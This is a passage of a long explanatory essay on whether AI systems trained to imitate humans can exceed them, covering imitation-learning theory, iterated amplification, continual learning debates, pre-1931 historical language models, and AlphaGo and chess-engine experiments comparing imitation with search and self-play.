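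For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact copy can transcend only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(r_a(s)-r_b(s))\,(g(a\mid s)-g(b\mid s))\big]>0$$

Here r_a(s) is expert a's average reward in situation s, and g(a | s) is the probability that a training example about s came from a. The product is positive wherever the better expert writes more of the examples. In the lawyer and doctor example, it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for both subjects.

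The proof compares the copy with each expert in turn. To beat a, the copy has to gain more from b's contributions where b is better than it loses where b is worse. To beat b, it needs the same from a's contributions. Adding the two requirements gives the condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee transcendence. If the lawyer also knew more medicine than the doctor, any mixture of the two would do worse than the lawyer alone.

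Cunningham makes a similar point about real text, arguing that language models work as well as they do only because people tend to write about what they know. He expects imitation to produce worse answers than the average person's on conspiracy theories, where the people who write the most may be the least accurate.

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas by building a fictional world, so that they knew all the right answers. It had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a person died or who governed a place. They used a language model to invent the names, so the models they trained could not have seen the facts before. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge and many false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained models on these paragraphs and tested whether they could complete sentences with the correct facts.

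In the denoising test, each expert knew as little as 20 percent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small model, was trained on 100 such experts and got more than 80 percent of the facts right at near-zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave the experts different specialties. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each knew only 1 percent of the facts. The model did better the more the experts kept to their own fields.

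These are large gains in breadth, but they depend on some expert in the data knowing each answer. The super-strong standard needs something more.

### Combining what different people know

Suppose two farmers have grown the same crop on the same kind of land. Both know that it yields 10 tons with irrigation and fertilizer. One also knows that it yields 7 tons without the fertilizer, and the other that it yields 6 without the irrigation. Neither has tried growing it with no irrigation and no fertilizer. If the two effects add up, a model that has read both farmers' records can infer a yield of 3 tons, which neither farmer could work out alone.

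Cunningham proves that an imitator can outperform the people it imitates in a simple mathematical model that assumes effects add together. In a real field they might not, and nothing in the records would reveal the error. He also suggests that a language model could translate between two languages when no living person speaks both, though he knew of no explicit confirmation.

Abreu and colleagues tested generalization with questions that took two facts to answer, such as which award the screenwriter of a film had received. One expert knew who wrote the film, and a different expert knew about the award. The researchers trained a larger, billion-parameter model on the experts' individual facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert could have worked out.

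The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34 percent of the two-step questions that crossed fields, compared with 20 percent for a baseline that relied on simple shortcuts. Rewriting the facts in more varied language raised the score to 37 percent. Letting the model name the screenwriter before answering raised it to over 60 percent. The researchers point out that this extra step turns generalization back into selection, because for each half of the question, some expert knows the answer.

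They suggest that a model will combine facts when this is simpler than memorizing every combination. Let F be the number of individual facts, D the number of two-step examples, and κ the fixed complexity that learning to combine adds. Combining is then simpler once D exceeds F + κ. In this experiment D was 80,000 and F was about 54,500, so the model should have combined facts unless κ was large, yet it usually failed to. The theory may explain why more two-step examples helped, but it doesn't seem to predict how many a real model needs.

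Later work suggests that training data is at least part of the problem. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports closing the gap between knowing two facts and combining them in a controlled two-step task. Its models had the usual design and saw no extra two-step examples, but the individual facts appeared differently during training. Both the new facts and the facts behind the model's two-step examples had to appear in a form that suited the second step, so that the model represented them in the same way.

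Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out skill discovery, which presumably means learning an ability that no demonstrator had, even in parts. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. The model might answer from the astronomers' mistaken theory if someone asks where Venus will be on June 16, but it might use the hidden pattern and answer more accurately if it has to complete "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". He didn't know of a clear case of a language model outperforming people this way.

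*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies Yudkowsky's argument about prediction to Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without working out the laws that govern them. The page adds that, in studies, language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

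### Many fast copies

A system can also get more done than a person without making better decisions. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI could learn general skills from people and then perform them faster and with fewer errors. It cites IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which considered possible sequences of moves somewhat as its programmers did, but far more quickly and accurately. Deep Blue relied on search, so it is better evidence that speed helps than that imitation does.

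Suppose a model does an office job as well as the average employee, but fifty times as fast. It would finish a year's work in about a week. In that same week, a thousand copies could do a year's work for a thousand employees, and the copies would not need to be trained separately.

Copies of an AI system help only with work that splits into independent parts. If 90 percent of a project can be divided among copies and the rest has to happen in sequence, a hundred copies finish about nine times as fast as one, and a million copies only about ten times as fast. Faster thinking shortens the sequential part as well, but it can't make cells grow faster or make a court decide sooner.

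Copies can also check each other's work by voting. If three workers each get a step wrong 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. But copies of one model will often share a mistake, like the chess players who share a blunder, and then adding more copies doesn't help. Sampling at a higher temperature gives more varied answers, but something then has to pick out the right one, and a program that checks answers already provides outcome feedback.

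Long tasks are another difficulty. A worker that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, this rises to 90 percent. Cunningham notes that a mistake can also take an imitator into a situation that no demonstrator faced. With nothing similar to copy, it becomes more likely to make another mistake.

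*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a somewhat more hopeful theoretical result for models that write out their reasoning. If a model reuses the same skill at every step, the error in the final answer is at most a multiple of the sum of the step errors, plus a term that shrinks with more training data. The multiple depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. This limits how badly errors can compound, but their sum still tends to grow with the number of steps, so a long task needs very reliable steps or a way to repair mistakes. In the paper's experiments, keeping explicit track of the current state was essential.

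### Training a model to imitate a group

Paul Christiano proposed using copies of a model to produce better demonstrations. In his method, iterated amplification, a model first learns to imitate a person answering questions. The person then splits a harder question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the model and combines their answers. A second model learns to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of the second model become the person's new assistants, and the process repeats.

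This resembles how Leela Chess Zero is trained, except that a group of assistants replaces the search. The demonstrator keeps improving, so a system that imitates it isn't limited to one person's ability.

The group can grow quickly. Suppose the person always uses three assistants. After one round, the new model imitates the work of four people (one person and three assistants). After two rounds it imitates 13, after five rounds 364, and after twenty rounds about five billion. The model never has to carry out all that work, because it has learned to give the answer directly.

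Christiano hoped that a system built this way could surpass people while still doing what they wanted, since its training wouldn't reward it for achieving results in the world. If the method worked well enough, it would undermine the claim that far exceeding human ability requires optimizing for outcomes. But each new model learns only the group's final answers, so it could reach them without the human reasoning and habits that produced them.

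Amplification assumes that hard problems split into parts that someone can handle without understanding the whole. Planning a large conference probably splits this way, but a mathematical proof may depend on an idea that comes only after months of absorbing the subject, and it isn't clear what smaller questions would lead to it.

It also assumes that errors don't accumulate. If each of the 364 people's contributions has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and any error spoils the result, the final answer is wrong about 30 percent of the time. That doesn't include mistakes the models make in learning to copy the group. Some of the assistants could check the others' work, but they would tend to miss misunderstandings they all share.

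In the best-known direct test, a small one from 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei applied the method to five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program stood in for the person and showed how to split each problem. The models learned to solve the tasks without seeing the correct answers, though somewhat more slowly than models that did see them. The experiment showed that repeated rounds of imitation can work when a good way to split the problem is already available, but it didn't test whether people can find one for an open-ended problem.

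In 2021, researchers at OpenAI tried a related approach to summarizing books. Their model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarized the whole book. Only about 5 percent of the results matched the quality of human-written summaries, and many read like lists of events. A book is easy to divide into passages, but its theme may not be apparent in any one of them. The training also used human ratings as rewards, so this wasn't a test of imitation alone.

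The fictional-world experiment tested splitting problems on a smaller scale. Breaking up the questions clearly helped, but the model scored only about 60 percent. It should have scored close to 100 percent if it had split every question correctly and reliably used the facts it knew.

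## Can an imitator copy how people learn and discover?

In Christiano's amplification, one wrong answer from an assistant can spoil the final result. An imitator working alone on a long task has a similar problem, and its mistakes also change the situations it faces next.

Suppose engineers train a driving system on recordings of careful drivers. Careful drivers rarely leave the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back to it. If the system steers slightly wrong and drifts half a meter to the right, it may make further mistakes and drift even further, a problem researchers call compounding error.

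### Why long tasks are harder to imitate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad compounding error can get. Suppose an imitator has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, measured in the situations that the expert would meet, and no step can cost more than 1. Over a task of T steps, the imitator's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

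$$\varepsilon T^2$$

The length enters twice because a longer task offers more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps to go wrong afterwards.

If an imitator errs once in a thousand steps and can never recover, every step from its first mistake onward counts as a failure. On average, it fails on about 5 steps in a 100-step task and about 370 in a 1,000-step task, so a task ten times longer has about 75 times as many failures. If it could recover immediately from every mistake, it would average only 0.1 failures in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

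One remedy, from 2011, is an algorithm called DAgger. The imitator acts during training, and the expert says what to do in the situations the imitator reaches, including the bad ones. This is still imitation, since the imitator never receives a reward. But DAgger requires an expert who can answer questions, and most people who wrote a language model's training text can't.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the squared penalty often disappears without this help. The older analysis counts mistakes step by step. Foster and colleagues instead analyzed the cross-entropy objective that language models use, and considered each run of the task as a whole. Until the imitator first departs from the expert's choices, both are in the same situations, so the important quantity is the chance that it ever departs. For an expert who always acts the same way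 in the same situation, they proved that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here π* is the expert's policy, n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the imitator can choose from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose success at the end of the task earns a reward of 1, the imitator has a million possible policies, and it learns from a thousand demonstrations. With δ at 5 percent, it falls short of the expert by at most 0.14, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step earns a reward, R and the bound grow only in proportion to the length of the task.

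This result applies when the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. It doesn't fully apply to experts who vary their choices, as people do. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed to match such an expert can still grow with the square of the task's length. The worst case occurs when the expert's different choices lead to very different results, so two equally good ways to phrase a sentence shouldn't cause much trouble. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that imitators did about as well on long tasks as on short ones. Their language experiments mostly showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

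The guarantee also assumes that the imitator can represent the expert's policy. That is reasonable if the expert's skill stays fixed. But a mathematician who spends two years on a problem may finish with concepts she didn't have when she started, and it isn't clear that a language model can represent a policy that changes in this way.

### Copying a learner with a frozen network

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. People do this all the time, but most current AI systems don't. A language model, for example, normally retains nothing from previous conversations.

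In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who also wrote *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argued that "you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn." His argument relies on the difference between a neural network's weights and its activations. The weights are parameters that normally stay fixed after training. The activations are temporary numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

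Suppose an RL system starts with random weights and learns the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. A second network watches the whole process and learns to imitate it. It can easily copy the finished player, but to copy the learner it would have to keep improving as the first network did while its own weights stayed frozen. Its activations would have to reproduce what the learner achieved by changing its weights. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where a million learning steps lead is to carry them out. A system that does this is running the learning algorithm itself, so it is no longer just an imitator.

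He grants that, in principle, an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the learner's algorithm and run it internally. But he thinks real networks come nowhere near this, and that imitating human learning presents the same difficulty as imitating the Breakout player. In his view, a language model can capture how people figure things out over seconds, but not over weeks or months.

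Byrnes illustrates this with a language model whose developers have removed linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from the training data. They then put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, the text it can take into account as it writes. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks or develop the subject further.

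The concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without knowing what multiplying by a matrix does, and can't understand that without knowing what a matrix is. A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. It would have to make sense of all these concepts within those layers, then start again for the next token, because its weights haven't changed. A student can read the same books for months, and her brain changes as she does, until sentences that meant nothing to her become clear. Byrnes adds that sending her notes back in time wouldn't help her earlier self much, because she would still have to learn the concepts.

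Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes described it. As indirect evidence, he points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models are more likely to fail on unusual private software with many interlocking parts. These observations fit his theory, but also the weaker claim that models currently learn less well from context than from training.

### Can notes replace learning?

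One critic agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought that later ones might pass. Within a single pass through the network, results from a late layer can't reach an earlier one. But each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so written reasoning can carry conclusions from the last layer into the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is and write itself a good explanation. The activations from that explanation would remain available as the model continued, and might work much like updated weights.

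Byrnes replied that the model's notes are just more text for it to read. The textbooks already explain matrices well, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. Another participant pointed out that the model loses much of its internal state at each step, because only the chosen token goes back to the first layer.

The critic's best answer was that a model could learn to write unusually useful notes. Reinforcement learning could reward it for finding explanations that suit its own early layers, for trying several versions, and for noticing when it still doesn't understand. This might be slow and messy, as the human development of linear algebra was. The critic also argued that automating AI research might not require a model to learn this deeply, since statistics and machine learning already supply most of the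 necessary concepts.

If the critic is right, written notes could overcome the limit on sequential steps, and Byrnes would be wrong about what language models can do. But the critic concedes much of Byrnes's point about imitation by doubting that training on text would produce the necessary skill and suggesting RL instead. Byrnes thinks RL would fail too, because the resulting network would still have to learn without changing its weights.

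Other replies propose changing the weights. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented a method in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for a language model. The commenter who raised it acknowledged that this wasn't imitation learning as such. Byrnes thought it also wasn't real continual learning, which would include building new concepts on earlier ones.

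Another commenter argued that Byrnes was wrong to blame imitation, because any transformer with fixed weights has a limited number of sequential steps per pass, however developers train it. A network designed to keep updating an internal state might imitate many learners and so learn a general rule for learning. This seems right, and Byrnes also believes that the limit extends beyond imitation. But developers would still have to find such a design and show that imitation could train it.

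Some researchers think they have already seen networks learn how to learn in this way. They train a transformer on records of RL systems improving, then test whether it improves on its own with its weights fixed. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have learned only the good strategies that appear late in the records. Someone who has watched a friend spend an hour finding a video game boss's weak point can beat the boss quickly without having learned how to find weak points.

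He suggested that a better test would cut off the records while the RL system is still mediocre and check whether the transformer surpasses everything it was shown. A commenter said one paper had shown a transformer doing this, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper's graph.

Even if Byrnes is right about frozen networks, it doesn't follow that further learning has to optimize for outcomes. Developers could keep training the model to predict text, with the linear algebra textbooks as additional data. Its weights would change, but it would still be imitating the textbooks' authors. This wouldn't help with a subject nobody has invented yet, since there would be no textbook.

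A model could try to write its own textbook and train on it, but Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could develop useful new concepts this way. A critic cited a successful mathematics system as a counterexample, and Byrnes replied that the system had relied on outcome feedback from a program that checks proofs.

### Could an imitator continue AlphaZero's progress?

Byrnes had an earlier version of this argument with Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher whose safety proposal relies on imitating people faithfully. Byrnes asked him to imagine that AlphaZero, a system that learns chess through self-play, stops training at a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. Researchers then train a transformer on AlphaZero's whole history, from its first random moves to its play at 2500. Byrnes asked whether the transformer could continue the trend and play at 3500, with its weights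 frozen and no games of its own to learn from. By the standard rating formula, a 2500 player would score only about 3 points in a thousand games against a 3500 player.

Both men agreed that this wouldn't work with current methods. Byrnes then asked why human science should be any different. People went from knowing nothing about nanotechnology in 1900 to partly understanding it in 2025, and a faithful enough imitator might be able to continue that progress. Byrnes thought both extrapolations were implausible. Wyeth answered that both could succeed with future imitation systems.

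But to make the comparison fair, Wyeth stipulated that his chess imitator would have access to AlphaZero's simulated games and would have to play about as many of them. It could then learn from who won, as AlphaZero did. Wyeth would still call this imitation, because the system would have learned how to learn by copying a teacher. Its new chess knowledge, however, would come from the games.

The pseudonymous writer gwern described how a language model might do something similar in Go. It could write out a position with an estimate of how good each move is, consider 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each, and use the results to correct its estimates. The model would then train on the corrected version and repeat the process. Byrnes didn't dispute that this could work, but he objected that the training updates the model's weights, so it isn't an example of a frozen imitator continuing to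 improve.

Later in the exchange, Wyeth agreed that an imitator would need to start from a good continual learning algorithm. Byrnes agreed that, if developers had a family of such algorithms that included a person's way of learning, imitation could in principle find the one that matched the person. They still disagreed about whether anyone could build such a system. Wyeth said that his doubts about language models had led him to make poor predictions, and he now leaned toward thinking that occasional further training on a model's own reasoning would be enough.

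Human science might be easier to continue than AlphaZero's progress, at least for a short distance. Scientists write down their reasons and failed attempts, and leave unfinished problems for others, while AlphaZero's games show that it improved but not why it changed its play. Byrnes doesn't think the linear algebra experiment would succeed even if the model could read the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject. Science is also harder to continue in one respect, because some discoveries depend on new measurements, while the rules of chess contain everything needed to find better moves.

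An AI imitating a scientist would also make errors that compound. Byrnes pointed out that if developers could imitate a person who keeps learning, they could run a million copies at a hundred times normal speed. Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for a thousand years, because no one has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right behavior would be.

### Models that have read only old text

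A more direct test of whether imitation can lead to discovery is to train a model only on text from before a discovery, then see whether it can make that discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Ordinary models are poorly suited to this test because their training data already describes the discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a modern model with 20 billion parameters could identify which of two candidate theories reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's account of relativistic mass did with Lorentz's. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and two were made up for comparison. With the original names, the model chose correctly 87 percent of the time. With the names replaced, its accuracy fell to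 48 percent, about the same as guessing. It still got the relativity case right every time because it could recognize the formula.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) avoid much of this problem by training talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They suggest testing whether such models can come up with later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 theory of computation or the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942, but don't report a result.

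Levine and colleagues tested whether such models could learn to program. No computer language existed in 1930, so the researchers put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

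Of these experiments, this one is closest to Byrnes's linear algebra test, and he would expect its weak results. But the models did improve, though slowly, as they got larger, and they saw examples rather than a textbook. A more informative test would be to give a larger historical model a textbook on a subject invented after its training cutoff, such as information theory. Researchers could compare what the model learns from reading the book in its context with what it learns from further training on it.

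Historical models also have weaknesses unrelated to imitation. All of talkie's training text came from scans of printed pages, and scanning errors make learning much less efficient. In a controlled comparison, models trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 percent. A model might therefore fail to discover relativity because scanning errors garbled the physics journals it was trained on.

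A success could also be misleading, because some later text evidently got past the filters. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. A single modern footnote about curved spacetime could ruin a test of whether a model can work out general relativity by itself. Levine and colleagues also used modern versions of Claude to help turn talkie into a conversation partner, which gave it some modern habits.

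Conversation isn't a reliable guide to what information talkie contains, either. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930*, its responses express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. But Levine and colleagues found details of that war in the same model.

Measuring how well historical models predict later text avoids this problem but raises another. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared several models on text from before and after their cutoffs, using bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Error was 41 percent higher on the later text for talkie's base model and 42 percent higher for a version of Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. The smallest increase, 19 percent, was for a much smaller model with an 1875 cutoff, which was already poor at predicting older text and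 so had less room to get worse. These increases are weak evidence about whether any of the models could foresee a discovery.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches the question theoretically, using a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how much the training data leaves out. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 50 are of species that appear only once in the records. The estimated chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. Similarly, counting the facts that appear only once in a model's training data helps estimate how much the model hasn't seen, which is where any discoveries must lie.

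According to the theory, discoveries lie on a small frontier of plausible guesses, beyond which nearly everything is false. But the frontier also contains false guesses, so a model that guesses boldly enough to make a discovery will also produce plausible errors. Someone then has to check which guesses are right, as astronomers did for general relativity by comparing its predictions with the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the sun.

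## What did search and self-play add in games?

Researchers can check a move in a board game just by playing on to see who wins, whereas checking general relativity took an eclipse and years of astronomy. This makes games the cleanest place to compare imitation with search and self-play, because researchers can train the same network design once on human games and once on its own games, then have the two versions play each other. The main results date from 2016 and 2017 and come from programs that could only play games.

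### How AlphaGo went beyond its human examples

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves, so no computer can examine every line of play.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) began with imitation. They trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. It correctly predicted 57 percent of the moves in games it hadn't seen, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier result.

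They then copied this network and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The imitation stage had taken three weeks. After one day of self-play, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original, which corresponds to a gap of at least 240 Elo points.

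The self-play games also provided data for a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained one on human games, but it memorized the results and did badly on new positions. It did much better when trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

Finally, the team combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by running many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows the moves that look best so far, with a bonus for moves that the imitation network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program estimates the winner in two ways. It uses the value network, and it quickly plays out the game with a small, fast network that also learned from human moves. It then uses the result to update its ratings of the moves that led there. After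 many simulations, the program plays the move that the search has tried most often.

The team rated several versions with parts missing:

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained network, no search | 1,517 |
| With search and quick playouts | 2,416 |
| With the value network as well | 2,890 |

The second version's networks had learned only by imitating people, with no self-play, yet search made it about 900 points stronger. Adding the value network, which depended on self-play, gained another 474 points. On the same scale, Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908. A version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines beat him 5–0 in October 2015.

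The team also found the search worked better when the human-trained network proposed the moves than when the stronger self-play network did. They suggest this is because people choose from a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. So AlphaGo relied on imitation to decide which moves to look at first, and on estimates of the outcome to choose among them.

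### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won a five-game match in Seoul 4–1 against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. The match's most famous move came in the second game, which Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) dates to March 10.

On move 37, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a black stone just beneath a lone white one elsewhere. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply, according to *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (Metz, 2016). In a caption published by Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui says the move contradicted all conventional teaching, and that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player choosing it.

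AlphaGo estimated that probability from what it had learned about human moves, and probabilities this small are hard to check. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone choosing at random would have picked any particular one about once in 325 tries. AlphaGo's estimate is about thirty times lower, which means it had learned that people avoid such moves.

An exact copy of human play would therefore make the move once in 10,000 such positions, and a copy sampled at near-zero temperature would never make it. Prompting a perfect predictor to continue a game that black wins would hardly help. If black wins half the time from this position, even a move that always wins only doubles in probability, to 2 in 10,000.

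AlphaGo's search could still reach the move because the bonus for a neglected move grows as the search continues. For move a in position s, the bonus is

$$U(s,a)=c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where P is the probability that the network gives the move, N counts how often the search has tried each move, and c is a constant, set to 5 in the 2016 program. Suppose P is 0.0001 and the search has run 100,000 simulations without trying the move. Its bonus is then about 0.16, on a scale where a loss counts as −1 and a win as 1. In an even game that can be enough for the search to try it. After that, what keeps the search coming back is how well the move turns out.

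The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of the move during self-play, and could easily have missed it if self-play had never explored such moves. "Must" seems a little strong to me, since AlphaGo also got evidence by looking ahead during the game. Either way, a record of the moves people prefer would have counted against it.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

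In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random parameters and repeated the following steps:

1. A single network looks at a position and gives every move a probability, p. It also estimates the result, v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
2. The search runs 1,600 simulations guided by p and v, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
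3. The program chooses a move using π and plays on in the same way until the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, and v moves closer to z.
5. The updated network guides the search in later games.

The quantity that training minimizes is

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player lost, this term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44.

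The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution over moves and the network's. An imitator of people minimizes the same objective, but with human moves as the target instead of the search's. Suppose 75 percent of the search's simulations went to one move, 19 percent to another and 6 percent to a third, while the network gave those moves probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent. The term would then be about 1.4, and it would fall to about 0.7 if the network matched the search exactly.

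The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters, θ, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001). It discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from memorizing its training games.

The network always has a somewhat stronger player to copy, as with Leela Chess Zero. To keep the program from settling on a few moves too early, the team added random noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search. They also let a new network take over producing games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best.

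### Human games and self-play, compared directly

To find out what self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design on human games. They combined each network with search, so both players could look ahead but had different training.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3 percent | 49.0 percent |
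| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours. The self-play version ended up much better at Go but worse at predicting professionals' moves. It was better at predicting which professional would win, according to the paper's table of prediction errors, although a sentence in the text states the opposite.

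The human games in this comparison came from amateurs, so a network trained on professionals' games might have done better. I doubt it would have closed the gap, because after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

A larger AlphaGo Zero network that trained for 40 days was far stronger than the three-day version, but it also predicted professionals' moves slightly better, at 51.3 percent, so self-play didn't move the program steadily away from human play. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It learned about "ladders", long zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

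AlphaGo Master, another version from 2017, used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from imitation didn't keep it at a human level. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11, though this result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used features that the team had designed by hand. Both programs far surpassed people, and the human games affected how training started more than how strong the programs became.

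### What search adds while playing

AlphaGo Zero's network can also play without searching, by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 and the full program at 5,185. The AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739.

After repeated training to copy a superhuman search, the network alone played about as well as the first AlphaGo did with search. That is impressive for a network that never looks ahead, but it is more than 2,000 Elo points below the full program. A network can learn part of what a search finds and still play much better by searching again in the position it faces.

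The pattern is similar in chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. In a tournament run for a 2024 chess paper, its move-choosing network was rated 1,777 alone and 2,470 with a search of 400 simulations per move.

### Copying an engine instead of people

The main experiment in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used imitation without search or self-play, but with a far better teacher, the chess engine Stockfish. The team took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave them about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. To play, a model chose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

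The largest model, with 270 million parameters, earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, below the 2713 of Stockfish, its teacher. The model sometimes failed to make progress in overwhelmingly won positions, so the team used Stockfish to choose among its top moves there.

The chess networks in *Transcendence*, which copied people, fell far short of this level, with ratings of about 1500. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest model had a fifth as many parameters and reached 2054 against programs. The ratings come from different opponents, so the gap is approximate, but the smaller network was clearly stronger.

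Stockfish also provided more detailed training data than human games do. A human game records one move per position, while Stockfish scored about thirty. When trained to predict only Stockfish's best move, the small model solved 66 percent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83 percent when trained on all the evaluations. Most of that difference seems to have come from the number of training examples.

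Much of the limit on networks that copy people, then, came from the teacher. Supervised training can take a network well past ordinary human play if a superhuman system provides the answers. But somebody has to build that system first, and Ruoss and colleagues say their method is unlikely to outperform it by much. Their model still plays worse than its teacher, Stockfish, because it has to judge each position without looking ahead.

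Networks of this kind can still do something that looks like planning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the team behind Leela, describes a 240-million-parameter network that found the long king march that grandmaster Nigel Short made famous.

The Maia networks, from the 2020 paper *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, were built to predict human moves, including mistakes, rather than to win, so they used no search. They were the same kind of network Leela uses, but trained on human games in nine versions, one for each skill level from about 1100 to 1900. The versions predicted between 46 and 52 percent of players' moves, and each did best on players near its own level. Much the same design can therefore produce a superhuman engine or a fairly convincing club player, depending on whose moves it learns from.

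### A superhuman player that amateurs can beat

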